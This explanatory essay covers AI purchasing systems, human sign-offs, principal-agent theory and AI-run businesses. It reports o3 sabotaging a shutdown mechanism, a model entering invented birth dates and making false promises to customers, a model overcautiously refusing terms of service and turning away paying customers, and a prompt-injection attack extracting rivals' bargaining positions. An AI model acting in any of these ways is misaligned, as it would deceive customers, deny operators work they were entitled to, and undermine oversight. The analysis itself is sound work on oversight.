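# AI systems as economic agents and the reliability of human sign-offs

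## What are economic agents and human sign-offs?

An economic agent is anyone or anything that chooses how resources are used. Households and firms are the textbook examples. An AI system acts as an economic agent when a company lets it pick suppliers, set prices, screen job applicants or place investments. Many companies require a person to approve the system's proposals before they take effect. This approval is a human sign-off, and it is meant to keep people in charge of decisions they no longer work out for themselves.

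Suppose a company that makes water pumps runs an AI purchasing system. When steel housings run low, the system looks for suppliers, asks for quotes, negotiates price and delivery dates, and drafts an order. A purchasing manager sees the draft on her screen, with the supplier's name, the total price and a two-line justification. When she clicks "approve", the company enters into a contract.

Real companies already work roughly this way. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes AI negotiators at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone that handle more binding supplier deals than any human team could. The start-up Lio sells a purchasing system much like the pump maker's. In an October 2026 interview, reported by Bao Yilong in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, its chief executive, Vladimir Keil, said that the system suggests each move in a negotiation and a person confirms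 it. As customers gain trust, they let the system negotiate alone, first over purchases of a few thousand dollars and later over tens or hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. This is the seller's own account, but it shows how companies can gradually give up sign-offs without ever deciding to abolish them.

### Four roles in one purchase

The pump maker's order involves four roles, which different parties can fill. Someone proposes the order, someone decides that it goes out, someone owns the proceeds (here, the money the company saves or loses), and someone answers for the order if the housings crack.

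*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decisions into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which to carry out), implementation, and monitoring (measuring and rewarding performance). It distinguishes the people who take these steps from the "residual claimants", who keep whatever remains after the organisation has made its promised payments. In a large corporation these are the shareholders, most of whom make no decisions for the company. Fama and Jensen argued that such organisations survive partly because the people who initiate and implement decisions are not the ones who ratify and monitor them. In the pump maker's case, software initiates the decision and a person ratifies it by signing off.

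Suppose the company now lets orders under $10,000 go out without the manager's approval. The AI system then both proposes and decides those orders. Ownership and responsibility stay with the company, which keeps the savings and can be sued by an unpaid supplier. Even for larger orders, some authority may have shifted to the system. If it shows the manager only one of forty candidate suppliers, the manager keeps formal authority (the right to decide), but the system holds much of the real authority (effective control over what is decided).

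The law keeps ownership and responsibility with people, but it can change. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI systems lack the registered legal identity that people and firms use to own land, make contracts and go to court. They sketch two remedies. Lawmakers could require every AI system that makes contracts to have a registered person or organisation answerable for all its actions. Or they could grant AI systems legal personhood, as they did for corporations, along with assets that a court could seize.

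Making the operator liable for everything is difficult because few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. The liability of someone who employs a human agent normally stops at the limits of that agent's authority, and those limits are unclear when the instruction is as broad as "make $1 million". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) finds the same difficulty when a founder staffs a start-up with AI systems instead of employees. *How to Count AIs* (2026) contends that holding only the human side liable would be perverse, and compares it to a legal system in which Walmart, but never the employee, could be held liable for an employee's murderous rampage. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a more radical scheme in which AI systems would have their own cryptographic wallets and own assets outright, so the proceeds would pass to them as well. This is still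 only a proposal, and the pump maker currently owns its housings and is liable for them.

### Principals, agents and divergent goals

The economic sense of "agent" matters most for the purchasing manager's problem. In economics, an agent carries out a task that a principal delegates. The agent may know things the principal doesn't, or want different things. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) describes the standard case, in which a corporation's shareholders are in conflict with its managers, who may enrich themselves, work too little, spend on perks or expand the firm beyond what serves its owners. The pump maker has a chain of such relationships, in which shareholders delegate to executives, executives delegate to the purchasing manager, and the purchasing manager now delegates to software.

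The company is also the AI system's operator, the person or organisation that deploys it and for which it is meant to act. (Some writers on automation use "operator" for the person at the controls. "Reviewer" is clearer for someone who checks proposals.)

Divergent goals are aims that an AI system pursues but its operator did not intend, whatever their cause. Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to incomplete contracts: a training objective cannot capture everything a designer cares about, just as a contract cannot cover every contingency. AI systems are therefore optimisers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A purchasing system trained to lower unit prices might come to favour suppliers that quote low and add charges later, without malice or anything like a wish. The cause can also lie outside the company. PYMNTS describes a research competition of more than 180,000 negotiations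 between AI systems, in which one strong performer used prompt injection, meaning text crafted to override another system's instructions, to make its opponents reveal their private bargaining positions. A system that reveals its operator's highest acceptable price is temporarily serving the other side's interests.

Divergent goals can be harder for a reviewer to notice than ordinary mistakes. If the system occasionally orders 1,000 housings instead of 100, the error is large and visible, and such errors need not favour anyone. A divergent goal pushes many decisions the same way. Hadfield and Koh point out that when AI systems shop for consumers in large markets, independent errors that average out to zero do not stop prices from reflecting what people want, but a shared bias toward certain marketplaces can. Similarly, each of five hundred orders may look reasonable to the manager even though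 together they steer the company toward a supplier it should have dropped.

### When a sign-off fails

Rubber-stamping means approving something without an examination that could have led to refusal. If the manager clears forty orders in two minutes between meetings, she is rubber-stamping, whether software or a junior colleague drafted them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to rely on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence against doing so. It can occur even when she examines an order carefully. She might notice that a quote is 15% higher than last year's but approve it because she assumes the system has information about the steel market that she lacks. She might also read that a supplier is close to bankruptcy but approve the order because the software shows no warning.

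A sign-off that fails in either way can leave a decision automated in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. The paper argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It counts oversight as meaningful only where human involvement improves the decisions, which is a stricter test than whether someone signed off.

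### Four kinds of oversight

People can check an AI system at different points. Engineers have ranked such arrangements at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places at the start of this research. Four kinds of arrangement are enough to cover purchasing.

*Approval before each action* lets the manager veto any email, counter-offer or order. This gives the finest control available but is also the most tiring, so most systems ask for approval only at chosen points. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes systems that need approval for every action from those that need it only at significant steps, such as making a payment, or only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.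 The threshold determines which actions the manager decides on and which the system can take alone. A spending threshold can also fail, since two orders of $9,000 would pass a $10,000 limit that would stop one order of $18,000.

*Approval of a plan* comes earlier and covers more. The manager might agree that the system will approach six suppliers, offer two-year terms and pay no more than $90 per housing, then leave it to do the work. IMDA suggests that in complex cases a reviewer may do better to edit the plan than just accept or reject it. The manager has the most influence at this stage because all the options are still open, but she cannot see the specific deals that will result.

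Under *supervision with power to stop*, the system acts without asking while a person watches and can interrupt. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an extreme version in which the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise change what the system does. Stopping a negotiation is easy if someone notices in time, but orders already sent are harder to reverse.

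*Review afterwards* means auditing finished purchases, usually a sample. It can handle more purchases than anyone could approve one by one, and it can reveal a gradual shift toward a bad supplier that is hard to see in single orders. But it happens after the money has been committed, and as the EDPS paper warns, errors in cases outside the sample may never be found.

Only approval of actions and approval of plans are strictly sign-offs, since only they hold a decision back until a person agrees. They can also require little thought. Feng and colleagues contrast a system that asks its user what a report should contain with one that picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Confirming the format takes one click, while answering the open question requires the user to think about what they want. The problems they leave open include how to keep approvers engaged enough to avoid "meaningless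 rubber stamping", and how to prevent a system with divergent goals from gradually talking inattentive users into risky actions.

### Approval rate and catch rate

How can anyone tell whether the pump maker's manager is doing her job? The figure closest to hand is her approval rate, the share of all proposals she lets through. Say she approves 97 of 100 orders. That could be the record of a careful reviewer or a careless one, and the number alone cannot settle which. What the company needs is her catch rate, the share of *bad* proposals that she refuses or corrects. Three managers with the same approval rate can differ completely (an order that the manager corrects counts here as refused):

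| Bad orders among 100 | Orders refused | Bad orders refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 97% | 100% |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 97% | 15% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 97% | 0% |

The approval rate does limit a reviewer's catch rate. If she refuses a share *r* of all proposals and a share *b* are bad, she can catch at most *r*/*b* of the bad ones. With 3% refused and 20% bad, she can catch at most 15% of them, even if every refusal is correct. But the company has to know *b* to calculate this limit, and if it could easily tell which proposals were bad, it would have little need for a reviewer.

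When bad proposals are rare, approval rates are even less informative about how well managers catch them. Suppose two managers review the same 1,000 orders, 20 of them bad, and neither refuses a good one. The manager who catches 18 bad orders lets 2 through and has an approval rate of 98.2%. The one who catches 3 lets 17 through and has an approval rate of 99.7%, only 1.5 percentage points higher.

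*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic took this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex, though it conceded that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the tool submits, perhaps because they read plans more closely, or just because plans give them more to disagree with.

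Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which proposals are bad, and the surest way to know is to plant them. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They refused it 13.6% of the time. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check. Unlike the 97% figure alone, the 13.6% figure is still evidence of how often people catch errors.

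Official guidance is similarly cautious about approval figures. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or modify an AI system's actions, and says that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. The EDPS paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system is accurate or that officers defer to it, so the EDPS paper treats the figure as a reason to ask questions.

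A high catch rate isn't enough either. A manager who refused every order would catch every bad one but leave the factory without housings, so wrongful refusals should count too. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Zhong (2025) that considers both. In simple yes-or-no decisions, it gives the final say to whoever has the highest ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced. Hadfield and Koh think this is likely to be a person at present, though "there is nothing inevitable about this".

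### Why the two questions belong together

How much it matters whether AI systems come to make most economic decisions depends on whether the people who approve those decisions catch the bad ones, and the reverse is also true. While the pump maker's manager writes most orders herself and the software drafts a few, careless approval does little harm. Once the software drafts nearly all of them, approval is one of the main ways left for her to affect what the company buys. She or her superiors can still set budgets, rewrite the system's instructions or replace it, but those measures affect purchasing in general, while approval lets her stop a particular order before the company pays for it.

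At that point, the value of the formal arrangement depends on the quality of the approval. Feng and colleagues argue that an AI system that needs only a user's simple approval to earn revenue carries similar risks to one that can earn it entirely alone, though a safety test might rate the first as less dangerous. Weak approvals across an economy would be one route to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI systems replace people in them, without any sudden takeover. Strong approvals would make that less likely, but even if the manager can refuse the supplier on her screen, she cannot choose one that the system never showed her.

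## How do organisations and markets constrain the people within them?

The pump maker's manager would have much the same problem if a person drafted her orders. A human buyer can also leave a good supplier off the list, whether by oversight or because a competing supplier buys him dinner. Companies have employed such people for centuries, and few rely on approval alone to control them. They tie pay to results, divide up tasks, audit the books and dismiss people, while customers, lenders and competitors constrain the company as a whole. Only some of these constraints also work on software, because others depend on the agent being human.

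### The cost of delegating

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage "other people's money", would never watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the complaint famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They argued that shares in large American companies were spread among so many people that control had passed from the owners to managers who owned little of the business. A shareholder who owns a thousandth of a company and spends a week checking on its executives does all of that work for a thousandth of the benefit.

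Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out what the separation of ownership and control costs and who pays for it. A founder who owns all of his company and spends a dollar of its money on a thicker carpet loses a dollar. If he sells 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more on carpet, and the cost to him keeps falling as he sells more shares.

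Suppose the pump maker's founder sells half of his company, which is worth $10 million. Each dollar the company spends on his perks now costs him only 50 cents, and he takes enough extra perks to lower the company's value by $200,000. Investors who foresee this pay $4.9 million for their half instead of $5 million, and his own half is also worth $4.9 million. He therefore bears the whole $200,000 loss, which gives him a reason to let the investors monitor him. If a $20,000 audit limits the loss from extra perks to $50,000, the company is worth $9.93 million. He is then $130,000 better off than without the audit, minus whatever the lost perks were worth to him.

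The $20,000 is a monitoring cost. The remaining $50,000 is what Jensen and Meckling call the residual loss, the harm done because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. They add a third cost, bonding, which the agent incurs to reassure the principal, for instance by accepting contractual limits on his decisions. Together these three make up agency costs. A company could reduce the residual loss with more audits, but at some point the audits would cost more than they save.

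Perks that a hired manager receives beyond the pay needed to hire him are an agency rent, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems could collect one. Jensen and Meckling saw a worse problem in managers with a small stake in the company, who may pass up profitable ventures to avoid learning a new technology. Shares and bonuses give such a manager a reason to make the effort, if the company can measure what it wants. But if the pump maker pays its buyer for low unit prices, he may favour the same deceptively cheap suppliers as a badly trained purchasing system would.

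### Dividing the work

Purchasing departments use a simpler version of Fama and Jensen's separation of proposing from ratifying. One employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the invoice. A buyer who invents a supplier can then get the invoice paid only if each of the other two colludes or fails to notice. Spending limits cap how much any one person can commit, and auditors reconstruct afterwards what people did. A board of directors approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the chief executive.

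The most detailed figures on how such controls perform come from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 2,402 cases from its members in which employees, managers or owners had enriched themselves at their organisation's expense. The median fraud cost $104,000, and the typical case ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. ACFE compared organisations that had each of 18 controls with organisations that lacked it. A few of the results:

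| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| External audit of accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
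| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

All 18 controls were associated with lower median losses, but that doesn't establish that the controls caused the reduction. Organisations with surprise audits differ from those without them in other ways, such as size. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 52% had surprise audits, compared with 16% of smaller ones. The sample also contains only frauds that someone discovered. Thefts that a control deters never enter the data. If a control turns up many petty thefts, the median loss falls even when the large thefts continue. These figures therefore can't be used to calculate what share of frauds a control catches.

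Tips exposed 43% of the known frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. External audits exposed no more than 3%, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts audited externally. ACFE points out that external audits mainly serve purposes other than finding fraud. External auditors' signatures are therefore a poor safeguard against theft.

Controls also fail against people who have the power to override them. The examiners blamed a third of the frauds mainly on missing controls and another 19% on someone overriding controls. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for ordinary employees. Dividing duties works less well when people collude. Groups of three or more took a median of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for people acting alone, though part of that gap may exist because large frauds require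 more people.

### Formal and real authority

Everyone knows in advance that stealing is wrong, so closer checks against theft generally improve behaviour. But when a company chooses a supplier, nobody knows at the outset which choice is right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this second kind of decision and explains why a sensible boss may approve proposals she has not examined.

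A boss has the formal authority to choose among several options that look alike before anyone investigates them. She and her subordinate each investigate. She learns what every option is worth with probability *E*, and he does with probability *e*; otherwise they learn nothing. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. Her favourite option would bring the company a profit *B*. His favourite would bring him some private benefit, such as less work or a better career, and the company *αB* on average. The number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far his interests coincide with hers. At least one option would do real damage, so neither wants to choose without knowing what the options are worth.

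If the boss knows the options, she picks her favourite, whatever he proposes. If she doesn't and he does, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither knows, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

In a simple example, a purchasing manager is in charge of a human buyer, and they have forty possible suppliers. One would save the company $100,000, another would save it nothing, and each of the other 38 would lose it $50,000. There is a 60% chance (*α* = 0.6) that the buyer prefers the supplier that is best for the company. Otherwise, he prefers the one that saves nothing. The manager is busy and learns the facts 20% of the time, while the buyer learns them 90% of the time.

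When he brings her a proposal and she knows nothing, she approves it because that is the best of her three options. Approving his choice is worth $60,000 on average, and refusing it is worth nothing. Picking one of the forty herself would lose $45,000 on average, since she would almost certainly pick a bad one.

| Who knows the facts | Probability | What happens | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
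| The manager (the buyer may too) | 20% | She picks the best supplier | $100,000 |
| Only the buyer | 72% | She approves his proposal | $60,000 |
| Neither | 8% | No contract | $0 |

The expected saving is $63,200. The manager always has formal authority, but the buyer has real authority 72% of the time. She is right to rubber-stamp his proposals, because approval is her best available choice. Forty percent of his proposals would save the company nothing, and she recognises one of these only when she happens to know the facts. She approves 92% of all his proposals and catches 20% of the ones that would save nothing.

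This depends on a poor proposal being harmless. If the buyer's poor choices lost more than $150,000 each, approving proposals unseen would cost more than it gained, and the manager should refuse any she had not checked. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss in this position can withhold approval until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules out such harm. Their boss also knows *α*, but a manager whose purchasing system may have divergent goals doesn't, and she could keep approving its proposals out of trust that was reasonable a year ago but may no longer be.

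In the model, closer checking by a manager gives her subordinate less reason to investigate, because he expects to be overruled more often. Suppose the manager raises her own chance of knowing the facts from 20% to 50%. If the buyer kept working as before, the expected saving would rise by $13,800. But if his effort falls in proportion to his chance of getting his way, his probability of success drops from 90% to about 56%, and the saving rises by only $3,675, before counting her time. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best-run organisations always overload their bosses. Urgency also shifts real authority downwards. They give the example of directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have time only to approve it.

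### Pressure from outside the firm

Jensen and Meckling described a company as a meeting point for contracts with workers, suppliers, customers and lenders. Many of these people can leave if they are dissatisfied. Customers who receive cracked pumps buy from another maker, and skilled machinists who dislike their treatment find another employer. Lenders cannot leave so easily once they have paid out, so they restrict what the borrower may do. Borrowers often propose the restrictions themselves, because a nervous lender charges more. *Stockholder, Manager, and Creditor Interests* (Jensen and Smith, 1985) analysed similar provisions in bonds, leases and insurance contracts.

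Managers also face competition for their jobs. Jensen and Meckling reasoned that the damage a manager can do depends on what it would cost to replace him. The same is true of a whole management team, which an outsider can replace by buying enough shares to take control. Aghion and Tirole treat this as delegation in which managers decide freely until someone pays to take the decision back. The expense of a takeover protects a good deal of bad management. For example, if a takeover costs $20 million in fees and premiums, managers who waste $15 million are fairly safe from it.

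Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described a constraint that works without anyone watching managers. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, because travellers on the other roads will run out of fuel. In the same way, firms that earn profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. An observer who sees only the survivors may wrongly credit them with foresight.

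Competition of this kind can also stop managers from keeping costly practices that they value, even if nobody wants those practices to end. Say the pump maker inspects every pump twice by hand because its owners are proud of the tradition, and the second inspection costs $15 a pump. Its other costs are $200 a pump, the same as its competitors'. At a price of $230, it earns $15 a pump, its competitors earn $30, and everyone stays in business. Then the competitors expand and the price falls to $210. The pump maker now loses $5 on each pump while the others still earn $10. Its owners can drop the second inspection, pay for it themselves until their money runs out, or close.

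The practice would last if customers paid $15 more for it, or if a law imposed the same cost on every pump maker. It would also last if the competitors had bad habits of their own. Alchian stressed that a firm needs only to do better than its actual competitors, not a perfect one, and that in a race someone wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Jensen and Meckling found that agency costs arise in competitive markets as well as monopolies. If executives at every pump maker fly business class, competition won't force them to fly economy.

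The argument from selection has two further limits. First, some survivors are just lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and each pair tosses coins until its two players are level again. After ten years of tossing for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a firm's long survival is weak evidence of skill. Second, where firms have market power, the survivors need not be those that seek the most profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, proved that a firm can improve its relative chances of survival by harming itself, so long as it harms its competitors more.

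### Orders need willing people

An executive who wants to do something shameful usually needs help. The economist Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, held that a worker accepts a boss's orders only within an "area of acceptance". Outside it, people refuse, resign, stall or tell someone. Aghion and Tirole argue that contracts or the law should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. An employee with a mortgage may not feel free to refuse, but the boss is still constrained by not knowing in advance who will refuse.

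In ACFE's data, tips exposed 43% of frauds, and employees supplied 55% of those tips. Reports from colleagues therefore uncovered roughly a quarter of all cases, compared with the 15% uncovered by internal auditors. Customers supplied another 21% of the tips and vendors 11%.

If an improper order needs five people and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. With twenty people it is 88%. The true figures would be lower because colleagues influence one another, and whole departments have kept quiet about things that any outsider would have reported. Still, a scheme that needs twenty people is much harder to carry out than one that needs two, and companies that automate their paperwork reduce the number of people needed.

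### Which constraints carry over to AI systems?

Lawyers and economists designed most of these constraints for people. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) sorted the traditional tools into incentives before the work, monitoring during it and enforcement afterwards, and concluded that none of the three has a simple equivalent for AI agents.

Pay cannot motivate a system that doesn't want money. Developers could make it want money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to solve. The reward that a developer specifies in training partly serves the same purpose as pay and can go wrong in the same way. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work but AI systems need not, so a developer can in principle design out shirking, which is part of the problem that pay addresses. They infer that monitoring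 and enforcement become unnecessary. That follows for shirking, but not for a system that works tirelessly toward the wrong goal, a possibility they take seriously in the same chapter.

If AI systems don't get discouraged, the loss of initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model may shrink too. The manager's buyer searched less once she began to overrule him. A purchasing system need not react that way, so she could check its proposals more often and still keep most of the $13,800. Her own time would then be the main limit on how often she checked.

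An operator can still dismiss a bad AI agent by switching it off, and owes it no severance pay. Dismissal works less well as a threat, because a threat deters only an agent that wants to continue. Kolt warns that giving AI systems this wish would also give them a reason to resist being switched off. Systems may resist even if developers don't intend it. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments on models from 2025, including one in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. If the pump maker has let all its human buyers go, it may also keep a mediocre purchasing system because replacing it is expensive, as Jensen and Meckling argued about managers.

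**Reputation** constrains a human buyer because future employers may hear how he behaved. Kolt doubts that AI systems are sensitive to stigma, but he notes an argument that their producers are, and might train the systems accordingly. A widely used system also has a record that customers can compare with those of other systems, so a bad record could drive customers away even if the system itself is insensitive to stigma.

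Liability currently constrains only an AI system's operator and others on the human side. A fine deters someone who has money and cares about losing it. Corporations, like AI systems, have no feelings about money, but their shareholders and managers do, and they can change how the company behaves. An operator who expects to pay for an AI purchasing system's mistakes has a similar reason to restrain it.

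Prison is a real risk for people, but it does not constrain software. In ACFE's study, victims referred 54% of the frauds to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. A manager who knowingly uses an AI system to commit a crime can still go to prison. But serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and when a system arrives at an illegal scheme that no one asked for, prosecutors may find that no one had the required intent or knowledge.

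Developers can partly substitute for conscience by training a system to refuse certain orders. Its refusals could be firmer than an employee's because it has no income to lose. But copies of one system are likely to make the same judgement, so adding more copies does little to raise the chance that one will refuse. If twenty clerks each independently have a 10% chance of refusing an improper order, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse. With twenty copies of a system that has the same 10% chance, the figure stays near 10%. Whoever can change the system's training or instructions can also change all twenty copies at once.

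Limited time constrains even dishonest people. A crooked buyer can negotiate only so many deals in a week, but an operator can copy an AI system as often as it likes. The reviewer's time then becomes the limit. A manager who spends eight hours a day checking 40 orders has twelve minutes for each. If software sends her 960, she has thirty seconds. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her chance of knowing the facts falls sharply, and real authority passes to the system although nobody decided that it should.

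The constraints that transfer best to AI systems limit what an agent *can* do and assume nothing about what it wants. Jensen and Meckling counted budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, and these may hold more firmly for software than for people. A purchasing system without access to the bank account cannot pay an invoice, whatever its reasoning. Some kinds of observation are also easier with AI systems. Kolt notes that developers can make them record their activities automatically and can run experiments on them that would be impossible with human agents. He adds that a system's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

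Dividing duties among AI systems needs more care. The company could have a second system check the first, but Kolt warns that the checker is open to the same failures. Human employees can conspire too, but they first have to find a willing colleague, whereas two copies of one model may be more like a single buyer who approves his own invoices.

Alchian's account of market selection applies fully to AI systems because it never depended on motives. Companies that use loss-making AI systems will tend to drop them or go out of business. But a purchasing system that steers 1% of the value of every deal to a favoured supplier, and still saves the company 5% compared with human buyers, would easily survive this selection.

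## How much economic decision-making do AI systems do now?

Nobody publishes a count of economic decisions sorted by who made them, and a count would mislead anyway, because one decision to build a factory may commit more money than the million orders a trading firm's software can place in a morning. A more useful approach is to identify who fills the four roles from the pump maker's order for each kind of decision, meaning who proposes, who decides, who owns the proceeds and who answers for the result. As of late 2026, companies have for years let narrow software make certain decisions alone, but only a few experimenters have put AI systems in charge of whole businesses.

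### Trading, pricing, credit and hiring

When a pension fund decides to sell two million shares, an algorithm usually splits the sale into small orders and chooses when and at what price to place each one. High-speed trading firms also let software choose what to buy and sell. Nobody signs off on individual orders, because an opportunity may last less than a thousandth of a second. People set limits beforehand, but those limits can fail. In August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital left old code running on one of its servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and lost more than $460 million. Knight also had to pay a fine, even though software had made the trading decisions.

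Online sellers delegate pricing in much the same way, often to very simple rules. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% with each round of updates, until the more expensive copy was listed at $23.7 million. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, identified more than 500 sellers who used pricing algorithms for best-selling products, so the practice was common a decade ago.

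Software can handle a consumer loan from start to finish. Upstart, an American company that assesses borrowers for banks, reported that 91% of its loans in the last quarter of 2024 needed no human involvement on its side. The lenders still choose which kinds of borrowers to accept, and they or the investors who buy the loans bear the losses.

Employers keep more of the final decision in hiring, but software often determines which applicants they see. Fuller and colleagues (2021) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, and 88% agreed that their screening systems rejected qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they did not match the exact criteria. If software cuts a list of six hundred applicants to six, the recruiter who interviews those six has formal authority over the appointment, but the software has already rejected the other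 594.

### Consumer agents that can buy things

These systems each handle one kind of decision, but the personal agents that technology companies began selling in 2026 can take on any errand a person can do online. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

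The number of accounts doesn't show how much money people let these agents spend. Someone might ask an agent to compare vacuum cleaners and then buy one herself, in which case the agent only makes a recommendation. If she instead connects a bank card and asks for "a good one under $200", she has also delegated the decision. She pays for the vacuum cleaner and owns it in both cases.

### Fifteen real businesses

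Running a company is harder for an AI system than buying a vacuum cleaner, because it has to decide what to sell. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, three leading models each came up with and started five businesses, then tried to make a profit from real customers. Andon Labs studies AI systems by letting them run shops, vending machines and other ventures.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) describes fifteen businesses run by AI models. Each began on 30 November 2026 with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models were not allowed to send strangers sales messages. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money.

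| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 | $447 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 | $1,711 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 | $1,410 |

The last column is revenue plus losses and excludes the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent least, but a model that did nothing would have done better by $89 per business. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help, and turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly.

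Fable's results are more informative because it found customers. Its best-selling ventures prepared energy-code reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. The funeral business took $338 from two orders but lost $503, so it spent about $420 per customer. All the trial's sales came through Google advertisements. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same spending would have brought in roughly $1,640 instead of $698, and Fable's five businesses together would nearly have broken even before computing costs.

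The models also differed in what they would do to get past an obstacle. Neon twice typed invented birth dates into sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Fable refused to enter a false birth date. An owner who looked only at the accounts would not learn any of this.

### A start-up in a simulator

Some AI models have made millions of dollars running simulated companies. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), built at Princeton, has models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. Each week the model can change prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with corporate customers and search a database of the company's records. It has no direct data on how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it must infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. Its score is the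 cash left on day 500, and bankruptcy ends the run.

Sixteen models each played three times. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. No other model finished any run with as much as the $1 million it started with, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Success was also unreliable. Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, and GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million at one point but ended with $33,000.

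A fixed set of rules with no AI model beat all the AI models, with $15.8 million. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers and bought computing capacity to match recent use. But Chen and colleagues had found its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, which no founder can do with a real market. The comparison therefore slightly favors the rules, but it suggests that most of the models would have done better by focusing steadily on a few customer groups.

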